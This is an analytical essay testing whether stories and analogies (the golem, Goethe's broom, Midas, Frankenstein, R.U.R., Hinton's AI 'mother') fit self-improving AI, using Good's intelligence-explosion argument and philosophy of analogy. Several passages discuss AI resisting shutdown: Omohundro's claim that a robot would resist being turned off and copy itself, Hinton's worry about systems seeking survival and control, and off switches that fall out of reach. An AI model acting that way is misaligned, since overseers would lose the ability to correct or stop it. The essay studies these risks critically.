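# Whether historical and literary analogies can represent self-improving artificial minds

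## What a self-improving mind is, and how to test a comparison with one

A self-improving artificial intelligence is a system whose own work makes it or its successors more capable. The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

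No machine yet fits that definition, so people usually explain it by comparison with something familiar, such as the golem (a clay servant in Jewish legend), Frankenstein's creature, the atomic bomb, the steam engine, or human evolution. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 comparisons for various kinds of AI. Some only make the subject vivid, but others imply a forecast, which a reader who accepts the comparison may also accept without noticing. To judge the forecast, the reader needs a clear idea of the machine and a way to test the comparison.

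### Good's argument, step by step

Good made his case in a few sentences. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later supplied the steps that Good had left to the reader. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
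4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The same goes for the new machine, and for the one after it, and the series leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so it is easy to overlook that it gives one machine every ability. A real system could write better code than any engineer and still choose its experiments badly, and then the third step would not follow.

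Good had a reason for thinking that machines would not stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. The filmmaker Barrat quotes the exchange in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's reply is a guess about how ability grows with spending, and the explosion argument does not support it.

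The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Chalmers calls the hidden premise of that step the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain that yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, there is no explosion, because even an endless series of machines never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If every generation instead gains 10 per cent, the twenty-fifth machine is more than ten times as capable as the first designer.

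Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold for every possible system, or forever. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for long enough that the system far exceeds human ability. That is reasonable, but it means that whether Good's "unquestionably" is justified depends on the particular system.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, since either could happen without the other. A speed explosion would occur if computer speed doubled after every two years of designers' work, and the designers were programs running on the new computers. The doublings would then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers says physical limits would eventually stop both explosions, though probably well beyond the human level.

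What a machine could design also differs from what anyone actually builds. Chalmers calls the obstacles "defeaters" and groups them into disasters, a lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention. He admits that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, because one can see a designer without chips or electricity either as a capable designer in bad circumstances or as one that never had the capacity.

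Finally, some researchers deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between a person and a program. Chalmers restates the argument without that assumption. He needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability. An explosion in that ability would also raise the abilities correlated with it, but not the rest. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to be linked in this way than happiness is. So even if Good's loop runs, the resulting system would not necessarily be superior in every field.

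This leaves open what the machines would aim at. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage tend to drop the condition. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had allowed for either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good later became more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

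### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

Superintelligence now usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. Chalmers requires the system to be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Self-improving AI, also called recursive self-improvement, is a different idea, because a system could help improve itself long before it was superintelligent. Chalmers notes that this process could in principle start well below the human level.

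Writers use the term for at least three situations, and a comparison that suits one may not suit the others.

The purest kind of self-improving mind is a program that rewrites itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical design for one, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles to this approach.

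Another case is an AI that helps engineers build its successor. AI companies already work this way. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. People still decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

An AI that did the whole job would also choose the research questions, run the experiments, recognise dead ends, train the next system and decide whether to use it. Good's argument needs something close to this, because his machine outdoes people at all of these tasks. If humans still have to do even one of them, the loop can go no faster than they can do that task.

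Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the whole idea, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The question is fair, because a person who studies for ten years remains the same person and keeps most of the same attachments, while a company's next model is a new object with its own training run. It inherits from the old model only through data, code and engineers' choices. Comparisons with a growing creature fit a program that rewrites itself better than they fit a series of separate models. They also make it easy to assume that the later system will have the earlier one's goals, which the process doesn't guarantee.

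### How an analogy supports a conclusion

Philosophers call the familiar side of an analogy the source and the less familiar side the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy in its basic form starts from known similarities between the two and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source, or has one like it. A metaphor also describes one thing in terms of another, with or without drawing an inference. The philosopher Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, finds the two hard to separate but observes that an analogy typically lists its similarities while a metaphor leaves them open.

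Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set such arguments out in columns. Her simplest example, which Bartha reproduces, concerns somebody who wonders whether there are humans on the moon:

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive analogy |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative analogy |
| humans | ? | neutral analogy |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the conclusion comes from these. The argument here is plainly bad, even though it has one similarity, roundness, and only one difference, air, because air matters far more than roundness to whether people can live somewhere. Hesse therefore required causal relations among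 the features of the source, and she ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential.

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) treats two situations as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things in them look alike. People use water in a pipe to reason about current in a wire, for example, though they look very different. But people are usually reminded of cases that are similar on the surface. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave people scenarios with the same underlying structure as popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. If this holds for AI, a talking robot from a film will come to mind far more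 readily than a case that has the right structure but looks different.

Structural similarity alone is not enough to justify an analogy either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about Mars to show that adding a similarity can weaken the inference. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, like Antarctica, whereas Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. The cold makes today's Mars a closer structural match to Antarctica, but it also makes it a worse place for life than ancient Mars was.

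Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the person making the argument must state how the known similarity is linked, in the source, to the similarity being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The moon example fails the second condition.

An analogy can meet Bartha's conditions and still mislead. The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general scheme will separate good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on particular facts. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones as a fluid would, so physicists wrongly concluded that heat, like a fluid, is conserved. Water waves and sound travel through a medium, so physicists supposed that light, which is also a wave, had one too, the ether. Both were serious arguments with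 a stated link, and a general warning about false analogies would not have stopped them. Physicists gave up these conclusions because of new facts about heat and light. Bartha's conditions are therefore more useful for rejecting a comparison than for proving one right. If a comparison meets them, it is worth investigating the target itself.

### What the comparison is for

How much likeness a comparison needs depends on what somebody wants from it.

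A comparison needs the most support when it is used as evidence for a prediction. Within the limits of the idealisation, engineers can predict certain stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a model made of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Hardly any comparison for AI comes near this standard. A forecast based on a looser comparison needs at least a known link that supports the prediction, and a check that nothing about the AI breaks that link.

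A comparison used only to suggest hypotheses can meet a much lower standard, provided that a test follows. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound, meperidine, and saw their tails curve into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also kill pain as morphine does. The resemblance was reason enough to test the guess, and trials on animals and then on people confirmed it.

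An analogy used for illustration needs only one matching relation, as long as the audience knows which one it is. Comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction may only mean that each step sets off the next. Estimating the explosion's speed from the behaviour of uranium would require more than that one match.

Comparisons cause trouble when people shift from one use of them to another. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light from heated gases for the patterns that tuning forks would produce. The idea guided their research for years, until quantum theory explained the light differently. An unhelpful comparison can last even longer when people keep collecting only data that fit it.

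### Four features to look for

Good's argument and the disputes around it suggest testing a comparison for four features: superiority across many fields, self-improvement, aims of its own, and ease of copying. This checklist is original to this reference. Sceptics dispute whether AI has some of these features, or ever will.

Superiority across many fields is part of Good's definition. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and he doubts that strength on those tasks brings the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. He also doubts that it leads to self-improvement itself, and cites an experiment in which AI agents, left alone with research questions, kept using approaches that had plainly failed.

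Aims are harder to define. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, does not think present AI systems start out with hostile purposes. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He worries about the subgoals a capable system would adopt along the way, above all staying in operation and gaining control, since both help with nearly any task. "Aims of its own" has to include subgoals like these, which nobody asked for, as well as any purpose the system acquires by accident in training.

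Cheap copying gets less attention than the other three, perhaps because few familiar things have it. Once a company has paid to train a model, it can run many copies. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Salvaggio objects that instances of one model all share the same training, and argues that a self-improving process needs more variety.

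A source that lacks one of the four features can still be useful if the conclusion doesn't depend on that feature. If the source can't be copied easily, for example, a comparison about obedience may still hold, but one about how fast a new ability spreads probably won't.

### Parents, children and Hinton's mother

The idea that AI is humanity's child and will one day outgrow its parents shows how this works. A child can surpass its parents at almost anything, and it grows up with aims that they influenced but did not choose. On these points the comparison is good, and it illustrates well how somebody can make a mind without controlling what becomes of it.

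The comparison with a child is much weaker on self-improvement. A brilliant daughter does not have still more brilliant children just because she is brilliant. Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligence. He notes that biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. The child also stays within the human range, however gifted it is, and its parents cannot make a thousand copies of it once they have raised it.

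Somebody might argue that because children who grow up in loving homes mostly care for their parents, an AI that its makers bring up well will care for people. Bartha would ask how the upbringing leads to the caring. In children, it presumably does so through an inborn readiness to form attachments, years of helplessness, and the opinion of relatives and neighbours. A developer cannot assume that any of these applies to an AI. Training on human writing may carry some of them over, but finding out requires examining AI systems rather than families.

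Hinton compares AI to a mother and humans to her baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He had looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and the only one he knew of was a baby and its mother (Rogelberg, 2025). "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He also offered the sort of link that Bartha asks for. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into shaping the maternal instinct, and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying.

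In Hesse's columns the proposal looks like this:

| Mother and baby (source) | Self-improving AI and people (target) | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|
| The mother is far more capable than the baby | A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than people | positive analogy |
| Evolution gave the mother a drive to protect the baby | Developers would have to create the drive | negative analogy |
| The baby grows up, and the gap closes | Each improved system widens the gap | negative analogy |
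| The mother cannot rewrite her instincts or design the next generation of mothers | The AI might do both | negative analogy |
| The mother meets the baby's needs | ? | neutral analogy |

Hinton uses the comparison with a mother and her baby to propose something to build, not to predict how AI will behave. It would fail as a prediction, because AI lacks the drive that makes mothers care, and Hinton himself expects AI without that drive to replace people. The comparison is useful as a proposal. One true case is enough to refute the claim that a more intelligent being must always dominate a less intelligent one. Researchers could also test the hypothesis it suggests, that training can produce a lasting protective drive. It is more doubtful that a baby really controls its mother. A baby can make her come when it cries, but it has no say in where the family lives or what she does for a living,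 and people who worry about losing control to AI are worried about decisions of that size.

The difficulty is whether the maternal instinct would last. In 2025 Hinton argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want people to die. This is reasonable, since a mind that cares about something has a reason to go on caring about it. But the argument covers only deliberate changes, and a drive could also fade by mistake as one system trains the next. Even if most systems kept the instinct, software is easy to copy, and a few uncaring systems might be enough to do the damage. By October 2026 Hinton himself had questioned, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, whether a protective drive could endure in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

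Other critics object to the roles of mother and baby. ABC 17 News reported that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, called Hinton's comparison "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A columnist at TechCentral.ie found it sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would answer most of the columnist's complaint but not Li's, because even a perfectly cared-for baby decides nothing, and many people would think it bad for humans to end up in that position.

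Hinton also compares AI to a tiger cub and to an alien. He has long used the cub, which is charming now but dangerous once grown, and ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) includes both the cub and the mother in its report from Tenerife. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "alien beings" that month. The three comparisons would conflict if they were predictions, because a tiger's nature is fixed from the start, the AI mother's makers are meant to choose her nature, and nobody knows anything about an alien in advance. They are compatible as illustrations, since the cub represents growth, the mother represents care across a gap in ability, and the alien represents how little anyone can assume.

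## What the older stories of artificial beings say

Most people first meet the idea of an artificial mind in a story, often an old one about a clay servant, an enchanted broom or a creature made from corpses. A story differs from a comparison with mothers or tiger cubs because somebody chose how it ends. The golem of Chełm crushes its maker in one version and only bruises him in another, and neither outcome is evidence about what a machine will do. Treating events in a story as observed cases means relying on fictional evidence, which is a mistake however good the story is.

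A story can offer a mechanism, such as how a safeguard fails. A reader can then ask whether a real machine could fail in the same way, as Bartha's two conditions require. The actual texts matter here because several of the best-known stories don't contain what people remember.

### The golem and its off switch

The earliest Jewish account of an artificial man is in the Talmud. A sage, Rava, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. Nothing goes wrong in this story. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) treats the man's muteness as the mark of his inferiority and compares speech to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The golem is nearly the opposite of present AI on this point, since present AI is very good at conversation.

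Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, thought that some early golems may have been clay figures that mystics performed rituals over and immediately destroyed. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* (2016), the online reissue of a 1997 folklore article, quotes his conclusion that golems of this kind do nothing in the sources.

The dangerous golem appears in seventeenth-century Poland. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* reproduces a 1674 letter about it by the folklorist Christoph Arnold. He wrote that Polish Jews made a man of clay, brought it to life with the name of God, and had it do the housework. It could not speak but understood orders, and they never let it leave the house. They wrote *emeth*, "truth", on its forehead. The golem grew every day, and before it became a threat they rubbed out the first letter. This left *meth*, "dead", and the golem collapsed into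 clay. Rabbi Elias of Chełm waited too long and could no longer reach the forehead. He told the golem to take off his shoes and erased the letter when it bent down, but the clay fell on him and crushed him.

Jacob Grimm printed the golem story in 1808, and his version influenced many Romantic writers. Ludewig (2022), in *„grandiose Gebärde der Legende“*, cites the same ending from Grimm, in which the maker ends up under the clay. In the version told by the rabbi's own descendants, he escaped with cuts and bruises.

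This is a good account of how an off switch can fail. The switch works to the end, but the owner eventually can't reach it. Because each day's growth is small, no particular day stands out as the last safe one. The rule about staying in the house doesn't help either, since the people in danger live there.

Vudka writes that in most stories the golem "becomes independent of its masters", but the golem of Chełm obeys every order, including the one that destroys it. The simple trick with the shoes works because the golem has become stronger but no cleverer. A system that could think better than its makers would presumably see through the trick. The golem also grows naturally, without any work of its own, so its growth isn't self-improvement.

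The Prague legend comes closer to a rebellion. In the Jewish Museum Berlin's version, Rabbi Loew's golem protects the ghetto until one day it flies into a rage, smashes buildings and uproots trees, and the rabbi has to pull the magic word out of its mouth. In Berthold Auerbach's novel *Spinoza* (1837), Ludewig explains, the golem rages because the rabbi, who turns it back into clay every Friday evening for the Sabbath, once forgets to. The writer Arnold Zweig, whom Ludewig also quotes, thought that most adaptations made the golem too human. For Zweig, the golem's power came from God, as did the Sabbath, and it broke loose because it would not violate a law with the same origin as itself. If he is right, the golem acts out of loyalty to an authority above its owner, not out of private ambition.

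A few golems are wiser than their makers but don't use that advantage to get out of control. In one medieval text that Vudka describes, an artificial man begs the sages who made him never to repeat the experiment, and they turn him to ashes. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* mentions another golem, made by the prophet Jeremiah, which erases a letter of its own inscription and warns him of the dangers of usurping God's role.

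Reading the golem story as a warning about technology also leaves out why anyone wanted a golem. The National Library of Israel's *The Golem* quotes the novelist Elie Wiesel, who wished that Rabbi Loew had let the golem go on defending the Jews and said he "would sleep more peacefully" with it still around. A community under attack has reasons to build a dangerous protector, and a story in which the golem is the only danger omits them.

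### Orders carried out to the letter

In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1797 poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), an apprentice tries one of his master's spells while the old sorcerer is out. He orders a broom to stand on two legs and fetch water for a bath, which it does quickly and well. When the tub is full, the apprentice finds that he has forgotten the word that makes the broom ordinary again, and it keeps bringing water.

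The broom does the same thing from beginning to end, and only the boy's view of it changes. At first he calls it an old servant. Once the floor is wet, he calls it a spiteful brute and a creature from hell, and he is frightened by the look on its face, although a broom has no face. The impressions of someone who has lost control of a machine are not reliable evidence of whether it has aims of its own.

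The boy then splits the broom with a hatchet, and both halves get up and fetch water. The copying takes no resources, and the boy causes it by trying to stop the broom. But the second broom is no better at fetching water than the first. Ten rounds of splitting every broom would have produced 1,024 brooms, all equally good at the job. The poem is only about copying, so people who use it to illustrate an intelligence explosion are adding the idea of improvement to it.

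The broom also doesn't try to save itself when the boy attacks it with a hatchet. By contrast, *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself unless its designers took special care.

The sorcerer finally saves the house by coming home and sending the brooms back to their corner in a few words. Such a rescue can be realistic for an ordinary program, because there is often an expert somewhere who knows how to stop it. It isn't realistic for a superintelligence, at least if the expert has to be human, since by definition no human is more competent than the machine. Any forecast that uses the poem's ending as reassurance about superintelligence therefore fails Bartha's second condition.

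The story of King Midas has no servant in it, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell made it the standard picture of a badly chosen objective. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers Midas a wish, and he asks that everything he touches turn to gold. When his bread and wine turn to gold too, he begs to be released, and Bacchus tells him to wash the gift off in a river. *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book, uses the name "King Midas problem" for cases where people give a machine a goal that leaves out something they care about, so that the better the machine is at pursuing the goal, the worse the result. In Russell's version, Midas loses his family and dies in misery. Ovid's Midas survives, and no family appears in the scene. (The daughter who turns to gold is usually credited to Nathaniel Hawthorne, in the nineteenth century.) Russell's changes suit his argument, since he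 is worried about cases in which nobody can take the wish back.

In one detail, Ovid's account of Midas fits present AI better than the popular version does. Bacchus is sorry that Midas didn't ask for something better, so he knows the wish is a bad one, but he grants it anyway. A modern language model, unlike the broom, usually understands what people mean by an ordinary request, and it would know when the bath is full. But that understanding does not settle what the model will do, because what it pursues depends on its training. In this comparison, the developers' wish is whatever the training rewarded. Russell's remedy is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. If Bacchus had worked this way, he would have asked Midas whether he wanted his food to turn to gold before granting the wish.

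Obedience can also do harm when the order is clear. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) discusses Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, from the 1590s, in which Artegall, the knight of justice, has an iron servant named Talus who thrashes lawbreakers and never disobeys. Talus has no judgement, so Artegall has to use his own to supervise him, but he gradually stops doing so. He lets Talus cut off a prisoner's hands and feet though he pities her, and eventually sends Talus alone throughout a kingdom to punish people. Falk concludes that a stupid machine can replace its owner's conscience without rebelling.

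Falk uses Talus, the iron servant of Artegall in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, to argue that fear of superintelligence, which he calls "Frankenstein Syndrome", distracts people from the stupid machines they already have. His main example is an image classifier from 2014, and his account of the best AI of his day is out of date. His reading of Spenser still holds, because Artegall would have had even less reason to supervise a servant whose judgement seemed good.

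### What Norbert Wiener took from the tales

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied these stories to AI well before Russell. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he used the sorcerer's apprentice to argue that people can understand a machine perfectly well but too late to prevent harm. If the boy had had to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

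Wiener took a different point from W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple with a magic talisman wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. He read it as a story about literal-mindedness, in which the magic grants the wish as worded, without the conditions the speaker took for granted. He combined the two points in a warning that Russell and others still quote: if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

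Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). Vudka reports that he wanted to take situations from religious books that closely resembled situations in cybernetics, and that he called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". The golem supplies the book's title and its religious theme of a creator facing his own creature. Wiener thought the creature might win because some programs had learned to play draughts better than the people who wrote them, and he used the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw again to illustrate the danger of magic. He also discussed machines that could reproduce themselves. The book therefore covers two of the four features, copying and an ability to surpass the maker, but Wiener took neither from the golem.

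This is a sound way to use a story, because Wiener's argument did not depend on how Goethe's broom behaves. His reasons for expecting machines to be literal-minded were that they act fast and pursue only the goals they have. The tales made those reasons easy to remember, but a reader who had never heard of Goethe could still check the argument.

Scholem, a scholar of the golem, applied the legend to computers with some humour. Vudka writes that in 1965 Scholem proposed the name "Golem Aleph" for one of the first computers built in Israel, and that in his speech at its inauguration he hoped the golem and its creators would develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

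### The creature that had the instructions

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is much closer to a superior mind than any golem. Falk calls him "the first modern superintelligence" because he goes from knowing nothing to being literate and cunning within months, and because Victor Frankenstein, the cleverest human in the book, cannot stop him.

The claim is a little too strong. Frankenstein's creature teaches himself to speak and read by spying on a family, and then reads Milton and Plutarch. He is also larger, faster and hardier than any person. But a gifted human could read the same books, and the creature discovers nothing that people did not already know. His mind is superhuman mostly in how fast he learns.

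The creature's aims are his own. Victor wanted a beautiful being that would be grateful to him, and when it opened its eyes he ran out of the room. Everyone else who sees the creature drives him away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, in one of the passages Ludewig quotes, and he offers to be virtuous again if Victor will make him happy. So the novel gives a cause for his hostility, as Bartha would want. He is lonely, and he needs company about as much as people do. Nobody has shown that a neglected AI system would suffer in this way, and the explanation doesn't apply to a system that has no need for company.

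In *Frankenstein*, the creature asks Victor for a mate. Victor agrees, but then tears the unfinished body apart as the creature watches. On WBUR's October 2025 radio programme *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, the political scientist Eileen Hunt said that Victor performs what is now a common thought experiment about superintelligence. In her account, he imagines that if he makes a second intelligent being, the pair might found a new species clever enough to destroy humanity and take over the world. Hunt compares this reasoning to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

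In *Frankenstein*, Victor fears that the creature and its proposed mate would have children, "a race of devils" who would threaten humanity. He imagines them reproducing in the ordinary way, slowly, one generation at a time, and never considers that they might design something better than themselves.

Shelley could easily have had Frankenstein's creature build his own mate. When he flees the laboratory he takes some clothes, and in a pocket he later finds Victor's journal of the four months before his creation, which describes every step of the work. By the time he wants a mate, he can read the journal. He learns quickly, and he wants her more than anything else. Yet he never tries to build her himself. He threatens Victor and tells him "You are my creator, but I am your master", but he still depends on Victor to make her. A self-improving AI would use the record of how it was made to do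 the work itself.

Victor also worries that the mate may not honor the creature's promise to leave Europe and live far from people. He reasons that she too will be a thinking being, and "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". This is probably the most useful passage in the book for anyone thinking about AI systems that help to build their successors. A company that has satisfied itself that one model is safe still needs to check the next one, even when the safe model helped to make it.

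### Which Frankenstein people use now

Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel was released in cinemas and on Netflix in autumn 2025, and commentators quickly applied it to AI. Their readings are surprisingly similar. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025), in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?*, argue that popular culture misreads Shelley, and that she warns against abandoning the dangerous things we create. McKinney, in *Thoughts on 'Frankenstein,' AI and the perils of our unfinished creation*, says Victor's tragedy is his refusal to take responsibility for what he has made. A year later, Patricca (2026) wrote "We are Victor now" in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, which makes the same diagnosis.

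This reading is more faithful to the novel than the old one, in which Victor's sin was to play God. It also suits people who want AI to go ahead with better supervision, because it does not blame Victor for making the creature. It supports the sound claim that whoever releases something dangerous ought to stay and deal with the consequences, whether or not the thing has feelings. It is much weaker as a prediction. It suggests that a creature with an attentive maker would have turned out well, and whether this applies to AI depends on what attention does to a system in training. AI companies, unlike Victor, do not abandon what they make. They test their models, retrain them and sell access to them, but they can do all of that without understanding them.

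Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) asks what people owe to something after they have made it. In the novel, Frankenstein clearly owes his creature a great deal, because it can suffer and says so. What people owe to an AI is an open question, and the comparison with the novel can't settle it.

Others focus on Victor Frankenstein instead of his creature. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, calls the monster a convenient story that distracts people from the doctor. He finds it odd that the people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity stand to gain the most from building it, and he would rather discuss lost jobs and the power of a few companies. In a clip that WBUR played, del Toro said he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of "the tech bros". His film also gives Victor a rich backer, an arms profiteer seeking immortality.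 Shelley's Victor has no investors or competitors and works in secret with his own hands. The film had to add the money to make him look like the head of an AI company, so anyone who relies on the novel alone will miss the pressure that such a person faces from investors and rivals.

The popular reading, that Victor's fault was abandoning his creature, leaves out the scene on the island. By then Victor has stopped running away. He has listened to the creature's story and accepted that he owes him something, and he must decide whether to build another. Better parenting would not settle that question. Hunt, who does take the scene seriously, thinks Victor answers it terribly, with a cruel act that leads to the remaining deaths, even though he means to protect humanity. One can agree with her that the act was cruel and still think he was right not to finish the second creature. Either way, this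 scene is the part of the book closest to self-improving AI, because it is about whether to create a successor.

### Robots that cannot build robots

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers from a substance resembling living matter. The robots are biological and look like people. Old Rossum discovered the substance, and his relative, an engineer, removed everything a worker did not need from the design. The robots become so cheap that they take over the world's work, governments use them as soldiers, and women stop having children. A company scientist then alters some of the robots to make them more human. They rise up and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

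During the siege, the managers hope to trade Rossum's manuscript, which contains the secret of making robots, for their lives. They find that Helena, the manager's wife, has burned it. The robots win the war but cannot make more robots, and their bodies wear out in about twenty years. They run the machinery as before, but it produces only lumps of dead flesh. Eventually they beg Alquist, who is not a scientist, to rediscover the formula.

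This is an odd ending to remember as the model of a machine takeover. The robots have numbers, strength, excellent memories and, by the end, a strong wish to rule, but they can't do research. The general manager explains early on that a robot could recite an encyclopaedia but never has an original idea. Robots already do nearly all the work in the factory that produces them, but people have kept the most important step for themselves, and without it production stops. Good's loop depends on people in the same way for as long as people do any part of the work.

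Helena could destroy Rossum's secret by burning it because he had written it on paper and kept only one copy. A company's recipe for an AI model would be much harder to destroy, since it consists of files on many machines. The company's existing models also already help to write those files. Čapek does give the robots a future, since two of them fall in love at the end and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. But they would continue their kind by reproducing, as Victor feared his creature and its mate would, rather than by designing their successors.

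### Whether the machines stand for machines

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at far more than a handful of classics. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) they surveyed about 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, mostly modern and from the English-speaking world, and sorted what they found into four pairs, each with a hope and the fear that goes with it:

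| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| immortality: much longer lives | inhumanity: the loss of one's identity |
| ease: a life without work | obsolescence: nobody needs one's work |
| gratification: machines fulfil one's desires | alienation: people no longer need each other |
| dominance: power over others | uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

In the survey's account, loss of control turns a hope into a fear. The story of the golem of Prague moves from dominance to uprising when the rabbi forgets the Sabbath, and *R.U.R.* moves through ease and obsolescence before its uprising starts. The survey classifies well-known works rather than a random sample, so it can't show how common each theme is. Its categories cover what machines do for people or to them, so a machine that improves itself has no category of its own and would appear only through its effects on human beings.

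In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), the political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience and was never meant as a forecast. Writers make their machines human-like and independent because the plot needs characters, and the machines often stand for human matters such as labour, oppression or what it means to be a person. In her view, people who take the stories literally get a false picture of the technology and overlook how companies and governments use it, for example for surveillance and discrimination.

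The older stories give her a good deal of support. *R.U.R.* is about workers. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* shows something similar for the golem of Prague, which first appears as a defender of Jews against the charge of ritual murder in Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 book. Rosenberg presented the book as an old eyewitness record, but he probably wrote it himself, in response to the trial of Leopold Hilsner, a Jew sentenced to death on such a charge in 1899. On this reading, the violent golem let Jewish writers work out how they felt about meeting violence with violence, so its rampage is part of an argument about pogroms and not an early insight into runaway technology.

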